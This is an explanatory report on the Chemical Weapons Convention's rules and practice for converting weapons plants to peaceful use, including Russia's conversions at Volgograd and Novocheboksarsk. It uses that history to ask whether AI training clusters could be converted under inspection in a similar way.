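# Converting Chemical Weapons Plants to Peaceful Use, and Whether AI Computing Clusters Could Be Converted the Same Way

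## Chemical weapons plants, AI clusters and the choice between destruction and conversion

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires states to eliminate both their stocks and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the treaty's inspections. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, and by the end of 2023 the OPCW's Director-General had certified all of them as eliminated, 74 by destruction and 23 by conversion, according to the organisation's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Conversion, an approved and inspected change to purposes the treaty does not prohibit, kept nearly a quarter of the declared plants in use.

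Governments may one day face a similar choice about AI clusters. An AI cluster is a large set of AI chips, connected by fast networks, that can work on one computation. The biggest clusters train the most capable AI models. If governments agreed to stop most companies and countries from training such models, they would have to decide what to do with the existing clusters. One option would be to convert them to other work under inspection. Chemical disarmament is a rare case in which states have tried that option with industrial plants, under a treaty, for more than two decades.

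The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, gives the same figures for chemical weapons plants as of August 2025. It adds that 13 states destroyed facilities and five converted them. Since only 14 states declared any, four must have done both and one must have converted all of its facilities. Syria had declared 27 facilities, all now destroyed, but its new authorities have since declared one more, according to The New Region, a news site that cites an OPCW report of 26 August 2026.

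### What the treaty bans

Members of the CWC promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. They also promise to destroy the weapons they hold and the facilities that produced them. These promises make up most of Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The treaty has 193 member states. Israel signed it but never completed ratification, while South Sudan, Egypt and North Korea never signed.

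Under the treaty, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient that reacts to form a toxic chemical) is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and domestic riot control. The definition does not depend on a list of substances, so the same chemical can be lawful or a weapon depending on the holder's purpose and the quantity held.

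It is hard for inspectors to check what chemicals are intended for across a whole industry, so the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine where inspectors look and how closely. The schedules rank chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much ordinary commerce depends on them.

| Schedule | Main criteria | Examples | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developed or used as a weapon, or closely related to such a chemical; little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard, ricin | 11 |
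| 2 | Significant risk; industry does not make it in large commercial quantities | Amiton, thiodiglycol | 42 |
| 3 | Some risk; industry may make it in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, phosphorus trichloride | 10 |

The inspection counts come from the OPCW, whose teams also made 137 visits that year to plants that make chemicals outside the three schedules but may have equipment that could serve a weapons programme. These visits made up more than two thirds of the year's 200 industry inspections, which gives some idea of how much of the chemical industry could have military uses.

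### The three bodies of the OPCW

Every member state has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's principal organ, which meets every year. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus after a further 24 hours of talks, it decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

The Conference elects the 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. The Council supervises the day-to-day running of the treaty, considers doubts about compliance and approves the inspection arrangements that the staff negotiate with states. Its seats follow a regional formula, and as a rule 16 of them go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, which gives the countries with the most to inspect a continuing say in how inspection works.

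The Technical Secretariat's staff consists of the Director-General, the inspectors and their scientific and administrative support. They may not take instructions from any government. They check declarations, visit sites and report what they find. When a state wants to convert a plant, the Council makes a recommendation, the Conference decides, and the Secretariat does the checking.

All three bodies have acted on Syria in recent years. In 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights over its possession and use of chemical weapons. In November 2025, a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, it gave the Council the power to restore them. By then Secretariat teams were visiting undeclared sites, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In July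 the Council restored Syria's vote and approved plans for destroying part of the newly declared stock, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). In November the Director-General told the Conference that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

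The Syrian case also shows a limit of the whole system. For more than a decade, the OPCW could verify the destruction of what Syria had declared, but not that the declaration was complete. The figure of 97 has the same limit because it includes only the plants that governments declared.

### Which plants count, and what must happen to them

Article II defines a production facility as any equipment, and any building that houses it, that was designed, built or used at any time since 1 January 1946 for either of two purposes.

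One job is the last stage of making the chemical, which the treaty calls the "final technological stage". The equipment counts if the material flowing through it would contain a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that can serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country. The other job is filling, which means loading chemicals into shells, bombs, bulk containers or the separate canisters of a binary weapon, whose ingredients mix only when it is used.

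The words "designed, built or used" make the definition broad. A plant that a state built to make nerve agent but never operated counts as a production facility, as does one that made mustard gas for a single season in 1950. But the definition covers only the end of the production chain, so it excludes a factory that makes a common ingredient, even if all of its output once went to a weapons plant.

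Article II exempts three kinds of facility. The first is any facility with the capacity to make less than one tonne a year of the chemicals in question. Capacity here means what a plant could produce in a year under the best conditions, regardless of its current output. The second is a plant where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product, if the chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of total output and the plant is open to declaration and inspection. The third is a small facility, limited to one per state, that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes such as testing protective equipment.

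Under Article V, a state must immediately stop all activity at a plant that meets the definition, except the work of closing it, and must complete the closure within 90 days of joining the treaty. Inspectors then verify that the plant stays shut. Destruction had to begin within a year of joining, and the original members had to finish it by April 2007, ten years after the treaty entered into force. The state that owns the plant pays for the destruction and normally for the inspection too.

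A state may instead request to convert a plant "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful facility that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. This standard does not require that the plant could never make weapons again, since the ordinary chemical industry had considerable capacity to make them.

### Why a chemical plant is dual-use

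Some insecticides and nerve agents are made from the same starting material in similar equipment. Many insecticides are organophosphates, phosphorus compounds that kill insects by blocking an enzyme that nerves need to switch off a signal. Sarin and VX block the same enzyme in people and are far more potent. Phosphorus trichloride, a corrosive liquid on Schedule 3, is a starting material for both kinds of chemical. Pesticide makers buy it in bulk, and weapons programmes have also used it. Making either product requires corrosion-resistant reactors and pipework, often lined with glass or a special alloy, and equipment for distilling the product and cleaning the waste gases. An inspector who saw only a glass-lined reactor could not tell whether it was used for insecticides or nerve agents.

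The schedules reflect this overlap. Amiton, now on Schedule 2, went on sale as an insecticide in the 1950s but proved too poisonous for farm use. Military chemists developed the V-series nerve agents, including VX, from the same line of research. Schedule 2 also covers a broad class of phosphorus compounds that could serve as precursors, but it exempts one by name, the insecticide fonofos.

A weapons plant still differs from a pesticide plant. Making pesticides doesn't require a machine that fills artillery shells with liquid, and a line that handles nerve agent needs far heavier containment than one that handles insecticide. Such equipment marks a plant as a weapons plant, and the plant can be converted only if that equipment is destroyed. The rest of the site (the tanks, boilers, power supply and general-purpose reactors) has obvious civilian uses.

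### Clusters, training and inference

An AI cluster has fewer kinds of parts than a chemical plant. The main parts are AI chips, usually graphics processors or similar designs that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Servers hold the chips, racks hold the servers, and cables and switches move data between chips at very high speed. The cluster also needs data storage, cooling and a power supply. A cluster of 100,000 chips can draw well over 100 megawatts.

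Operators use clusters for two main kinds of work. The first is training, which creates or improves a model. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and shift all the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this a great many times. Because every chip must share its results with the others at almost every step, a large training run depends on the fast network as much as on the chips.

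Inference runs a trained model to answer requests, without changing its parameters. A few chips can often handle a request by themselves, so thousands of small groups of chips can work in parallel with little traffic between them.

The size of either job is measurable in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total that a training run uses measures the size of the run. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Inference needs only the first two. For a model of N parameters and a text of D tokens:

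training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but achieving 40 per cent of that in practice, would deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish the training in 3 million seconds, or about five weeks. Writing a 1,000-token answer with the finished model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, tens of billions of times less than training. The same cluster could generate answers for those five weeks instead of training a model.

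A cluster's FLOP per second is roughly equivalent to a chemical plant's tonnes per year. Both measure the equipment's capacity, regardless of how it is used. A limit in FLOP could also exempt small users from the rules, as the CWC's one-tonne exemption does.

Training and inference have become harder to separate than these definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour what worked. Producing the attempts is inference, so a cluster can spend most of its time on inference while contributing to a training run.

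### When conversion would matter

Suppose that a group of governments, worried about the risks of the most capable AI, agrees that only a joint international project may train frontier models, meaning models at or beyond the current limit of capability. Several researchers have proposed agreements like this. When the agreement takes effect, companies and states outside the project own clusters that they built to train frontier models, which they may no longer do.

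Dismantling the clusters would come closest to Article V's default, but it would scrap costly machines that could be running hospital software or weather models, and owners would fight it. Leaving the clusters idle avoids demolition but keeps the danger. Their reactivation time, which is how long a closed or converted facility would need to resume the banned activity, could be very short, since an idle cluster can start again as soon as someone restores the power. Idle chips also lose value each year as better ones appear, so the owner bears much of the cost of destruction while the other parties get little of the safety it would bring.

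The remaining option is conversion, in which a cluster that once did frontier training may do only other declared work, under inspection. The cluster would keep its economic value, but it might also keep nearly everything it needs to resume frontier training. A chemical weapons plant loses its filling lines and nerve agent equipment when it is converted, and inspectors can see that they are gone. It is much less obvious what to remove from a cluster, because the same chips do both kinds of work. Which features made conversion acceptable for chemical plants, and does an AI cluster have them?

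## The treaty's rules for converting a plant

Part V of the treaty's Verification Annex, which has the same legal force as the articles, sets the conditions for converting a chemical weapons plant. The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* gives the text of Part V, most of which concerns closing and demolishing plants. Section D, which starts at paragraph 64, lets a state convert a plant instead of destroying it. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a commentary written before the treaty took effect, explains the purpose of many of these rules. It calls conversion a "significant departure" from the principle that states should destroy all their weapons plants.

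### Specialised and standard equipment

The annex divides a weapons plant's equipment into specialised and standard. The OPCW's text of the treaty defines specialised equipment to include every filling machine and the whole main production train, which covers the reactors, the equipment for separating and purifying the product, the heat exchangers of the final stage, and anything else that touches the agent or would touch it if the plant ran. It also includes items specially designed, built or installed for weapons production, such as parts in high-nickel alloys, special air filters, containment enclosures, custom control panels and dedicated spares. Standard equipment is everything else, such as production equipment in general use across the chemical industry, fire-fighting gear, security cameras and telephones.

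Under this definition, an item can be specialised because of where it stood in the plant, whatever its design. A reactor that any pesticide maker could buy counts as specialised if it was in the final stage of a nerve agent line. Inspectors therefore check a reactor against a list instead of working out what it is for. Each state must declare the plant's capacity, the chemicals it made, the tonnage of each and the dates of production, along with an inventory of its buildings, specialised equipment and spare parts.

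The treaty classifies buildings in a similar way. A building is specialised if it contains specialised equipment set up for production or filling, or if it has features that distinguish it from normal chemical buildings.

A state that destroys a plant must physically destroy all of it, including ordinary pumps and sheds. If it converts the plant instead, it may keep the standard equipment, and it may keep the buildings once it has removed their special features, but it must still destroy all the specialised equipment.

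Factories that made only the non-chemical parts of weapons, such as empty shell casings, face looser rules. The state must destroy the moulds, dies and other equipment that served only this purpose, but it can convert the buildings and standard machinery without asking permission or hosting routine inspections. The U.S. government's explanation is that shaping metal and plastic is generic work and poses no special risk.

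### The request

A state can request conversion for a plant that already does peaceful work when the treaty takes effect for that state, or for one that it plans to use that way. If the plant is already in peaceful use, the request must reach the Director-General within 30 days. A planned conversion has a longer timetable:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The state closes the plant | 90 days after joining the treaty |
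| The state submits its request | 30 days after deciding to convert, and at most 4 years after joining |
| Inspectors make an initial visit | 90 days after the request arrives |
| States consult, if any of them objects | Up to 90 days |
| The state and the OPCW conclude a facility agreement | 90 days after approval |
| The state submits detailed plans | At least 180 days before work starts |
| The Council and the state agree on the plans | At least 60 days before work starts |
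| The state completes the conversion | 6 years after the treaty entered into force, so by April 2003 |

The four-year limit stops a government from holding a closed weapons plant in reserve indefinitely while it considers civilian uses for it.

Every request needs a detailed justification. For a planned conversion, this must include the economic needs behind it, presumably because the state can't yet point to jobs and customers as it could for a plant already in use. The state must also submit a general conversion plan that names each chemical the plant will make, process or consume, with yearly quantities and a flow diagram. The plan also lists the buildings that will stay, any changes to them, the equipment the new work will use, and the equipment the state will remove and destroy.

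The plan must also describe what every other facility on the same site does. Without this rule, a state could present a harmless converted unit while a neighboring unit carried out the missing stages of a weapons process.

Lastly, the state must explain in detail how its measures will prevent a standby capability, meaning the ability to return quickly to making weapons. This puts the burden of proof on the state rather than the OPCW. The state may also offer extra measures to build confidence.

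### Closure while the decision is pending

A state may not start converting a plant just because it has asked for permission. If the conversion is only planned, the state must close the plant as if it were going to demolish it. It must keep people out of the buildings except for agreed tasks, disconnect the process controls and utilities, and decommission the protective systems that staff needed to run the plant safely. It must also fit blind flanges, solid plates that block a pipe, so that nobody can add or remove chemicals or supply heat, cooling or power to the equipment, and cut the road and rail links that heavy transport would use.

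Each measure blocks a particular way of cheating. According to the U.S. government, the flanges prevent secret production through the existing pipework, and cutting the transport links makes it hard to move machinery or bulk chemicals. The state may carry out maintenance only for safety. It may not replace process equipment, alter how the equipment works or produce any chemicals, even harmless ones, because legitimate production could hide illicit production.

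A plant already in peaceful use can keep running while states consider the request, but only if its government certifies that the work uses no specialised equipment or buildings and that the government has made any such equipment and buildings inactive by the same closure methods. The U.S. government describes such a plant as physically but not yet legally converted. If the plant is running and the government has not taken these steps, the Director-General must tell the Executive Council immediately. The Council can then order the government to shut the plant, remove equipment or alter buildings by a set date, and it suspends the request until the government complies. If inspectors return after that date and find that the government has not complied, the whole plant must stop operating.

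### Seals and inspections at closed plants

Inspectors first visit a declared weapons plant between 90 and 120 days after the state joins the treaty. They confirm that production has stopped, check the inventory and attach temporary seals. If the closure looks inadequate, the Director-General can request further measures, but the state may decline and discuss the matter instead. The U.S. government explains that states have this choice because some measures may be impractical, for example if they conflict with the plant's safety rules.

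A facility agreement then specifies the permanent seals and other monitoring devices, which must be in place within 240 days after the state joins the treaty. These are meant to reveal any restart of production or removal of a declared item. If a monitoring system detects an irregularity, the Secretariat must immediately determine whether a faulty instrument or activity at the plant caused it, and visit the plant if necessary.

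The Secretariat may inspect each closed plant up to four times a year, with 48 hours' notice before the team arrives. Visits to service the monitoring equipment do not count towards the four. Inspectors have access to every part of the plant and choose which items on the inventory to examine. The Secretariat must choose plants so that a government cannot predict when its own will be inspected.

Two days' notice of an inspection is tolerable at a closed plant because the plant is inert and sealed, though it would be generous at a working factory. To hide a violation, a cheat would have to remove the product, clean the reactors, refit the flanges and replace the broken seals with convincing copies within those two days.

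### From inspection to approval

After a request arrives, inspectors visit the plant to check the information in the request, study the plant's technical features and assess the conditions under which peaceful use could be acceptable. The Director-General then reports to the Council, the Conference and every member state, and recommends what the requesting state must do to convert the plant and assure others that it will stay peaceful. This gives the states that vote on the request an account of the plant that does not come from its owner.

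The Conference decides whether to approve a request, but only after the Council recommends approval, and the Conference can attach conditions. If any state objects, interested states have up to 90 days to seek a solution they can all accept. The Conference then decides under its usual voting rule, so a single objector can delay a request but cannot veto it in the Conference. The U.S. government says the treaty requires both bodies' approval because conversion departs so far from the general duty to destroy.

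After approval, the state and the OPCW must conclude a facility agreement before conversion can begin. The agreement sets the conditions for converting and using the plant, including how inspectors will check it. If the state could start earlier, it might remove or scrap equipment before anyone had agreed how to account for it.

The detailed plans come next. They contain a schedule, layouts of the plant before and after conversion, and an inventory of what the state will destroy or modify and how it will treat each item. They also cover the inspectors' living conditions. The Secretariat uses them to write a plan for verifying the work, and the Council and the state must agree on the conversion and verification plans together.

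Any single member of the Council can hold up the combined plan and start consultations by objecting to it. If the consultations fail, the dispute goes to the Conference. Meanwhile, the state can go ahead with the parts of the plan that nobody disputes.

If the Council and the state cannot agree on how to verify the conversion, it proceeds under continuous monitoring by on-site instruments and inspectors. Because this is the heaviest form of inspection, a state that wants a lighter one has good reason to compromise.

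### The deadline for completion, and paragraph 72bis

The six years allowed for conversion began when the treaty itself entered into force, so the deadline was the same for every state. An original member that waited the full four years before submitting a request had two years left. The initial inspection, the consultations and the facility agreement could take 90 days each, or 270 days, which would leave about 15 months for building work. In practice, the time left for building could be much shorter, because the Conference normally meets only once a year.

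The fixed date also meant that a state joining after April 2003 could not convert anything. Member states changed this in 2005 by adding paragraph 72bis, after Libya joined too late to use Section D. At its second regular session after such a state joins, the Council sets a deadline for conversion requests. If the Conference approves a request, it must set "the earliest practicable deadline" for finishing the work. The state must finish as soon as possible, and no later than six years after the treaty enters into force for it. All other rules in Section D apply unchanged.

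The amendment gives late joiners an opportunity similar to the one original members had, without letting them delay. The Council can set a much shorter deadline for requests than the four years in the original text, and the Conference is supposed to set a conversion deadline shorter than the six-year maximum where it can.

### What a converted plant may do

A converted plant may not produce, process or consume any chemical on Schedule 1 or Schedule 2. Ordinary factories may handle Schedule 2 chemicals if their governments declare the activity and accept inspections. An ordinary factory could therefore use thiodiglycol as an ingredient in ink, but a converted plant could not. The owner of a converted plant cannot cite a civilian purpose as an excuse, because the presence of a Schedule 2 chemical there is a breach whatever the owner intended.

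The plant also may not produce highly toxic chemicals, or do any other work that needs special equipment for highly toxic or highly corrosive substances, unless the Council finds that this would pose "no risk to the object and purpose" of the treaty. The Council must apply toxicity and corrosiveness criteria approved by the Conference. Without this restriction, a state could destroy its corrosion-resistant reactors and containment enclosures under inspection, then buy new ones to make a lawful but very poisonous pesticide. Within a few years it would have much of its old plant back and could justify every item as civilian equipment.

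Section D does not ban Schedule 3 chemicals by name. Two of them, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, are poisons that armies used in the First World War, so a state would presumably need the Council's permission under the toxicity rule to make either one in a converted plant.

These limits support the general standard in Article V, which compares a converted plant with ordinary peaceful ones. The U.S. government notes that this comparison excludes plants that serve protective, military or law enforcement purposes. A government therefore cannot justify keeping leftover equipment on the grounds that a tear gas factory or a defence laboratory has the same equipment.

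### Ten years of access, and what follows

Once the Director-General certifies that a conversion is complete, the state must give inspectors unimpeded access to the plant at any time for ten years. Inspectors may observe every area, activity and piece of equipment, and check that activities meet the conditions that the Council and the Conference set. The state must also report each year on what the plant does.

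Inspectors have broader access to a converted plant than to a closed weapons plant, where the treaty allows at most four inspections a year. Seals and blocked pipes cannot replace inspectors at a converted plant, because chemicals are flowing through it and its staff know the process.

Inspectors may take samples from any part of the plant and analyse them for Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. They can also look for the stable by-products and breakdown products of Schedule 1 chemicals. Some breakdown products of a nerve agent last much longer than the agent itself, so a sample can show that a reactor once held the agent even if the operator has since flushed it out.

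Inspectors have a right to unimpeded access only at the converted plant. On the rest of the site they get managed access, which means the host may protect secrets, for example by covering sensitive equipment, while still letting the team check compliance. This makes it harder to move banned work to the building next door and gives some protection to neighbouring businesses that never made weapons.

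After ten years, the Council decides on "the nature of continued verification measures", taking the Secretariat's advice into account. This wording suggests that the checks must continue and that the Council decides only what form they take. Article V also subjects all converted plants to systematic verification without giving an end date. But the treaty contains no default rules for this later period. The Secretariat proposed general guidelines in April 2009, and the Council did not approve a decision on them until February 2012, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2012).

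### Who pays for the inspections

A state pays for verification at its weapons plants under paragraph 19 of Article V, and at its converted plants under Section D, unless the Council decides otherwise. If two or more states already inspect each other's plants under their own agreement, the Council can limit the OPCW to a supplementary role, and all members then share the cost of that role according to the United Nations scale of contributions.

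The general rule prevents a state from keeping a valuable factory while other members pay to check that it is safe. It also gives states a financial reason to destroy a plant rather than convert it. Once inspectors confirm that a state has destroyed everything on a plant's inventory, the Secretariat ends its checks and removes its instruments. A state that converts the plant has to expect at least ten more years of inspection bills.

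The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* describes the obligation as one to reimburse the full costs of verification. The OPCW's *Costs of Verification under Articles IV and V* (1998), a decision of the Conference, defines those costs more narrowly. For each day of inspection, the state pays 1/365 of an average inspector's annual salary for each member of the team. Inspectors do not work every day of the year, so the general budget covers part of their pay.

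The state also pays for some of the desk work. Under the decision, each inspection of a production facility adds a charge for two team members to spend three days planning and two days writing the report, or ten working days in all. The decision allows no further charges of this kind.

The sums had become small by 2018. In its budget for that year, the OPCW expected about €1.1 million in reimbursements for checks on both weapons and production plants, compared with €65.5 million in regular contributions from members.

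### Temporary conversion into a destruction plant

The treaty also lets a state temporarily convert a weapons plant into one that destroys chemical weapons. This can be practical because the weapons plant already has equipment for containing and handling the agent. But a permanent conversion would require the state to destroy that equipment, so the negotiators needed a different safeguard.

Returning a temporarily converted plant to weapons production must take at least as long as restarting a weapons plant that is closed and under maintenance. This is the only rule in Part V that measures standby capability in time, a measure that would also suit AI clusters. The standard is much weaker than the one for permanent conversion, which compares the plant with an ordinary peaceful factory, because a closed weapons plant may still contain its whole production line.

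Close supervision makes up for some of this weakness. The state must give notice at least 150 days before it starts to convert the plant, and inspectors may then visit to work out what checks they will need. The state and the Secretariat must reach a transition agreement on seals, monitoring equipment and inspections before the state removes any part of the plant or touches an existing seal. The agreement keeps the plant under supervision during the building work, when workers have good reasons to break seals and reconnect pipes.

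Once the plant starts destroying weapons, it comes under the treaty's rules for destruction plants. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, notes that OPCW inspectors must be present whenever a state destroys chemical weapons. Inspectors also have access to the parts of the plant not used for destruction, where a state might otherwise keep a production line ready.

The other safeguard is demolition. A temporarily converted plant still counts towards the production capacity that the state must eliminate. As soon as the state no longer needs the plant for destroying weapons, the rules for closed weapons plants apply again and the state must demolish it. The treaty set April 2007 as the latest date for this, the same deadline that original members had for destroying plants that made Schedule 1 chemicals. They had to destroy their other weapons plants by April 2002.

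## Russia: converting the nerve agent plants at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk

Russia declared 24 production facilities and planned to convert 16 of them, as Patel reported in *Costs and Benefits of the Chemical Weapons Disarmament* (2005), a study for a research centre in Bonn. If Russia kept to its plan, it carried out about 70 per cent of the world's 23 conversions. Several of the Russian plants stood in two chemical works on the Volga, both called Khimprom. The works at Volgograd had made the nerve agents sarin and soman, and the one at Novocheboksarsk a close relative of VX.

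### Weapons units inside civilian works

The Soviet Union typically put its weapons units inside large civilian chemical complexes, as Tucker and Vogel explained in *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How* (2000). The industrial association Soyuzorgsintez included weapons plants and research facilities and directed production, according to *Russia Chemical Overview*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. Civilian work could be very close to military work. At one of the plants Russia later declared, a wing of Building 9 made high-pressure hoses for farm machinery from 1958 to 1994, Patel reports.

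Demolishing a weapons plant's ordinary buildings and machinery might not matter much on a remote military site, but in a working chemical complex, neighbouring units could use the buildings, pipes and power lines.

Russia was also short of money. In 2000 an OPCW official said Russia could pay only 10 per cent of the cost of demilitarising its production facilities (Brugger, *Russia to Miss CWC Deadline*, 2000). It also had almost 40,000 tons of chemical weapons to destroy, at an estimated cost of about $11 billion, and had destroyed none by that spring. The government therefore much preferred converting plants so they could earn an income to paying for their demolition.

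Some of the plants had switched to civilian production years before the treaty took effect, but they still counted as weapons production facilities under it. Russia stopped making chemical weapons in 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons*, and by 1989 one of the plants was making permethrin, a common insecticide.

The United States, which had the other large stockpile, mostly chose to demolish its plants. Patel thinks conversion was closer to a necessity for Russia, although Russia had to attempt it during economic and political upheaval. The United States faced fewer obstacles to conversion but had less reason to hurry.

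### The dispute before ratification

On 22 September 1995, while governments were still preparing for the treaty to take effect, Russia's delegation circulated an informal working paper called *The Issue of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities*. American officials had complained in 1994 that Russia was not being open about its poison gas, and their questions to Moscow had delayed the Senate's vote on the treaty. In August 1996 the US government prepared to raise its concerns about the treaty with the Russians, and a month later opponents in the Senate blocked a vote on ratification.

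The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect, and Russia followed in November. Negotiators had settled the text of the conversion rules years earlier, so the two governments could argue only about how strictly to apply them, including how much of a plant Russia had to destroy and when a conversion was finished. The second issue was still causing problems in 2003.

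### What the two works had made

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet industry began making sarin on a large scale in 1958 or 1959, soman in 1967 and V-series agents in 1972. In the early 1980s it built special storage facilities at several industrial sites, including Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk.

The treaty counts production units separately, so one chemical works could contain several declared facilities. At Volgograd these included the sarin and soman units and a third unit for DF, from which both agents are made. A plant at Novocheboksarsk made the VX-type agent and filled munitions with it. A Russian official also listed a unit there for loading sub-munitions (small bombs) into larger weapons, and named two chemical intermediates, chloroether and aminomercaptan, apparently as products of the same works. The list comes from a June 2003 American diplomatic cable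 in *Cablegate*, a collection of leaked cables on the New Zealand news site Scoop.

About 3,000 people worked at the Novocheboksarsk weapons plant in the 1970s and 1980s, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Poison Stockpiles*. Some told the newspaper they had spent four hours a day in rubber suits.

The specialised equipment at these units had to be eliminated. In 1997 and 1998 the United States authorised money for this work through Cooperative Threat Reduction, its programme for dismantling former Soviet weapons. Tucker and Vogel say the money was for destroying militarily relevant production equipment and ventilation systems at Volgograd and at the VX filling plant in Novocheboksarsk.

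At Novocheboksarsk, the Russians also planned to destroy Building 350. They planned to keep Buildings 352 and 353 temporarily to house the equipment for destroying it, which delayed the conversion of both buildings. Russia could keep the standard buildings and machinery at both sites, and the destruction requirement did not cover the surrounding civilian works.

### Approvals from 1999 to 2003

The Conference of the States Parties approved two Russian conversions on 29 June 1999. The OPCW's *Request from the Russian Federation for Conversion of a Chemical Weapons Production* (1999) covers a facility at Novocheboksarsk, and an OPCW decision with the same title covers one at Volgograd. Each decision is a single sentence and attaches no conditions of its own. At its next session the Conference approved more conversions, including a plant at Chapaevsk that had filled munitions with a mixture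 of mustard gas and lewisite, another blister agent (OPCW, *Request from the Russian Federation to Use the Chemical Weapons Production Facility*, 2000), and the DF unit at Volgograd (OPCW, *Request by the Russian Federation to Use the Chemical Weapons Production Facility*, 2000).

| Facility | Council recommends approval | Conference approves |
|---|---|---|
| Khimprom, Novocheboksarsk | 26 March 1999 | 29 June 1999 |
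| Khimprom, Volgograd | 23 June 1999 | 29 June 1999 |
| Filling plant, Chapaevsk | 2 December 1999 | 17 May 2000 |
| DF unit, Khimprom, Volgograd | 7 April 2000 | 17 May 2000 |

How long a plant waited for the Conference's approval depended mostly on when the Conference next met. The Conference approved the first Volgograd request six days after the Council's recommendation, while Chapaevsk waited more than five months for the Conference to meet.

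Brugger reported that by early May 2000 Russia had submitted 13 requests and the Council had approved six. The OPCW had certified only three of Russia's 24 plants as destroyed.

The combined plans for conversion and verification took years longer. In June 2003 the Council approved four of them, including those for the sarin and soman plants, but put off the plan for the VX-type plant at Novocheboksarsk, according to another cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The treaty's deadline for completing these conversions had passed two months earlier.

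### When is a conversion finished?

At the same Council session, Russia announced that it had completed 15 of its 16 conversions and was waiting for the OPCW to certify them. A report from the OPCW's Technical Secretariat a week earlier had said otherwise. In private talks, American diplomats learned that the two sides meant different things by "completed".

The Russians considered a conversion complete once the plant could no longer make chemical weapons, so in their view the only unfinished work was in Buildings 352 and 353 at Novocheboksarsk. The Americans and the Secretariat thought that a plant also had to install the civilian process Russia had promised and start producing "widgets", as the American cable puts it. According to the cable, the treaty supports the American reading.

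Russia's count of 15 plants included some whose conversion plans the Council had approved only that week, although approval was supposed to come before the work began. The sarin and soman plants must have been among the 15, since Russia treated Novocheboksarsk as the only exception.

The Russian position had some logic. Removing the reactors, filling machines and special ventilation disarms a plant, and leaving the building unused afterwards does not make it more dangerous. The American reading also made certification depend on the market, so a government could meet all of the treaty's military requirements and still be denied certification for lack of customers.

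But Russia had obtained permission on the basis of a civilian use. If it could stop converting once the weapons equipment was gone, it could keep an empty plant that it would otherwise have had to demolish, including the standard equipment and the connections to the works next door. An empty plant is also harder for inspectors to judge, because they can't compare purchases with output as they could at a working paint factory, and have to ask why the owner is keeping it. The American reading seems closer to the purpose of the rules, which allow conversion only for a compelling need.

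Patel describes certified plants as "no longer capable of being used" to produce chemical weapons, which sounds more like the Russian test. The OPCW had certified nine conversions worldwide by the end of 2003. Even if all nine were Russian, at least six of the 15 plants that Russia had described in June as finished still had no certificate.

The Council responded to the delays by adding a note to its report, at the Americans' request, saying that states should tell it about unfinished conversions at its last regular session each year. The Director-General should also report on progress after each annual inspection of such a plant, and a state that changed its schedule should submit an amended plan as soon as possible. These measures did not settle what "completed" meant, but they made delays harder to overlook.

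The Executive Council was still discussing Russian matters under its agenda item on conversion in March 2008, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifty-Second Session of the Executive Council* (2008). The OPCW has since certified all 24 Russian plants, and at least seven of the 16 planned conversions must have received certificates after 2003, well beyond the original deadline.

### Did the treaty's conditions make conversion unprofitable?

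Sonia Ben Ouagrham argued in the *Nonproliferation Review* in 2000 that the treaty's conditions conflicted with commercially viable conversion. The rules give her argument considerable support.

The equipment that a converted plant must scrap is often among its most useful. Corrosion-resistant reactors and high-nickel alloy parts are expensive, and pesticide makers want them too. Without them, the plant's main advantage over a new competitor is some buildings and ordinary machinery, in a location that the new owner didn't choose.

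The limits on products cause a similar problem. Staff at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk knew phosphorus chemistry, but the ban on Schedule 2 chemicals ruled out a broad class of phosphorus compounds. The plants could still make paint or plastic bottles, but many other factories could make these too, without a weapons history or inspectors.

Changing course is also a problem, because a conversion plan has to forecast products and quantities, and businesses often get such forecasts wrong. Patel mentions a Russian plant that set up a unit to make the insecticide cypermethrin but had to develop another project when the market changed. An investor would also have to accept ten years of inspections.

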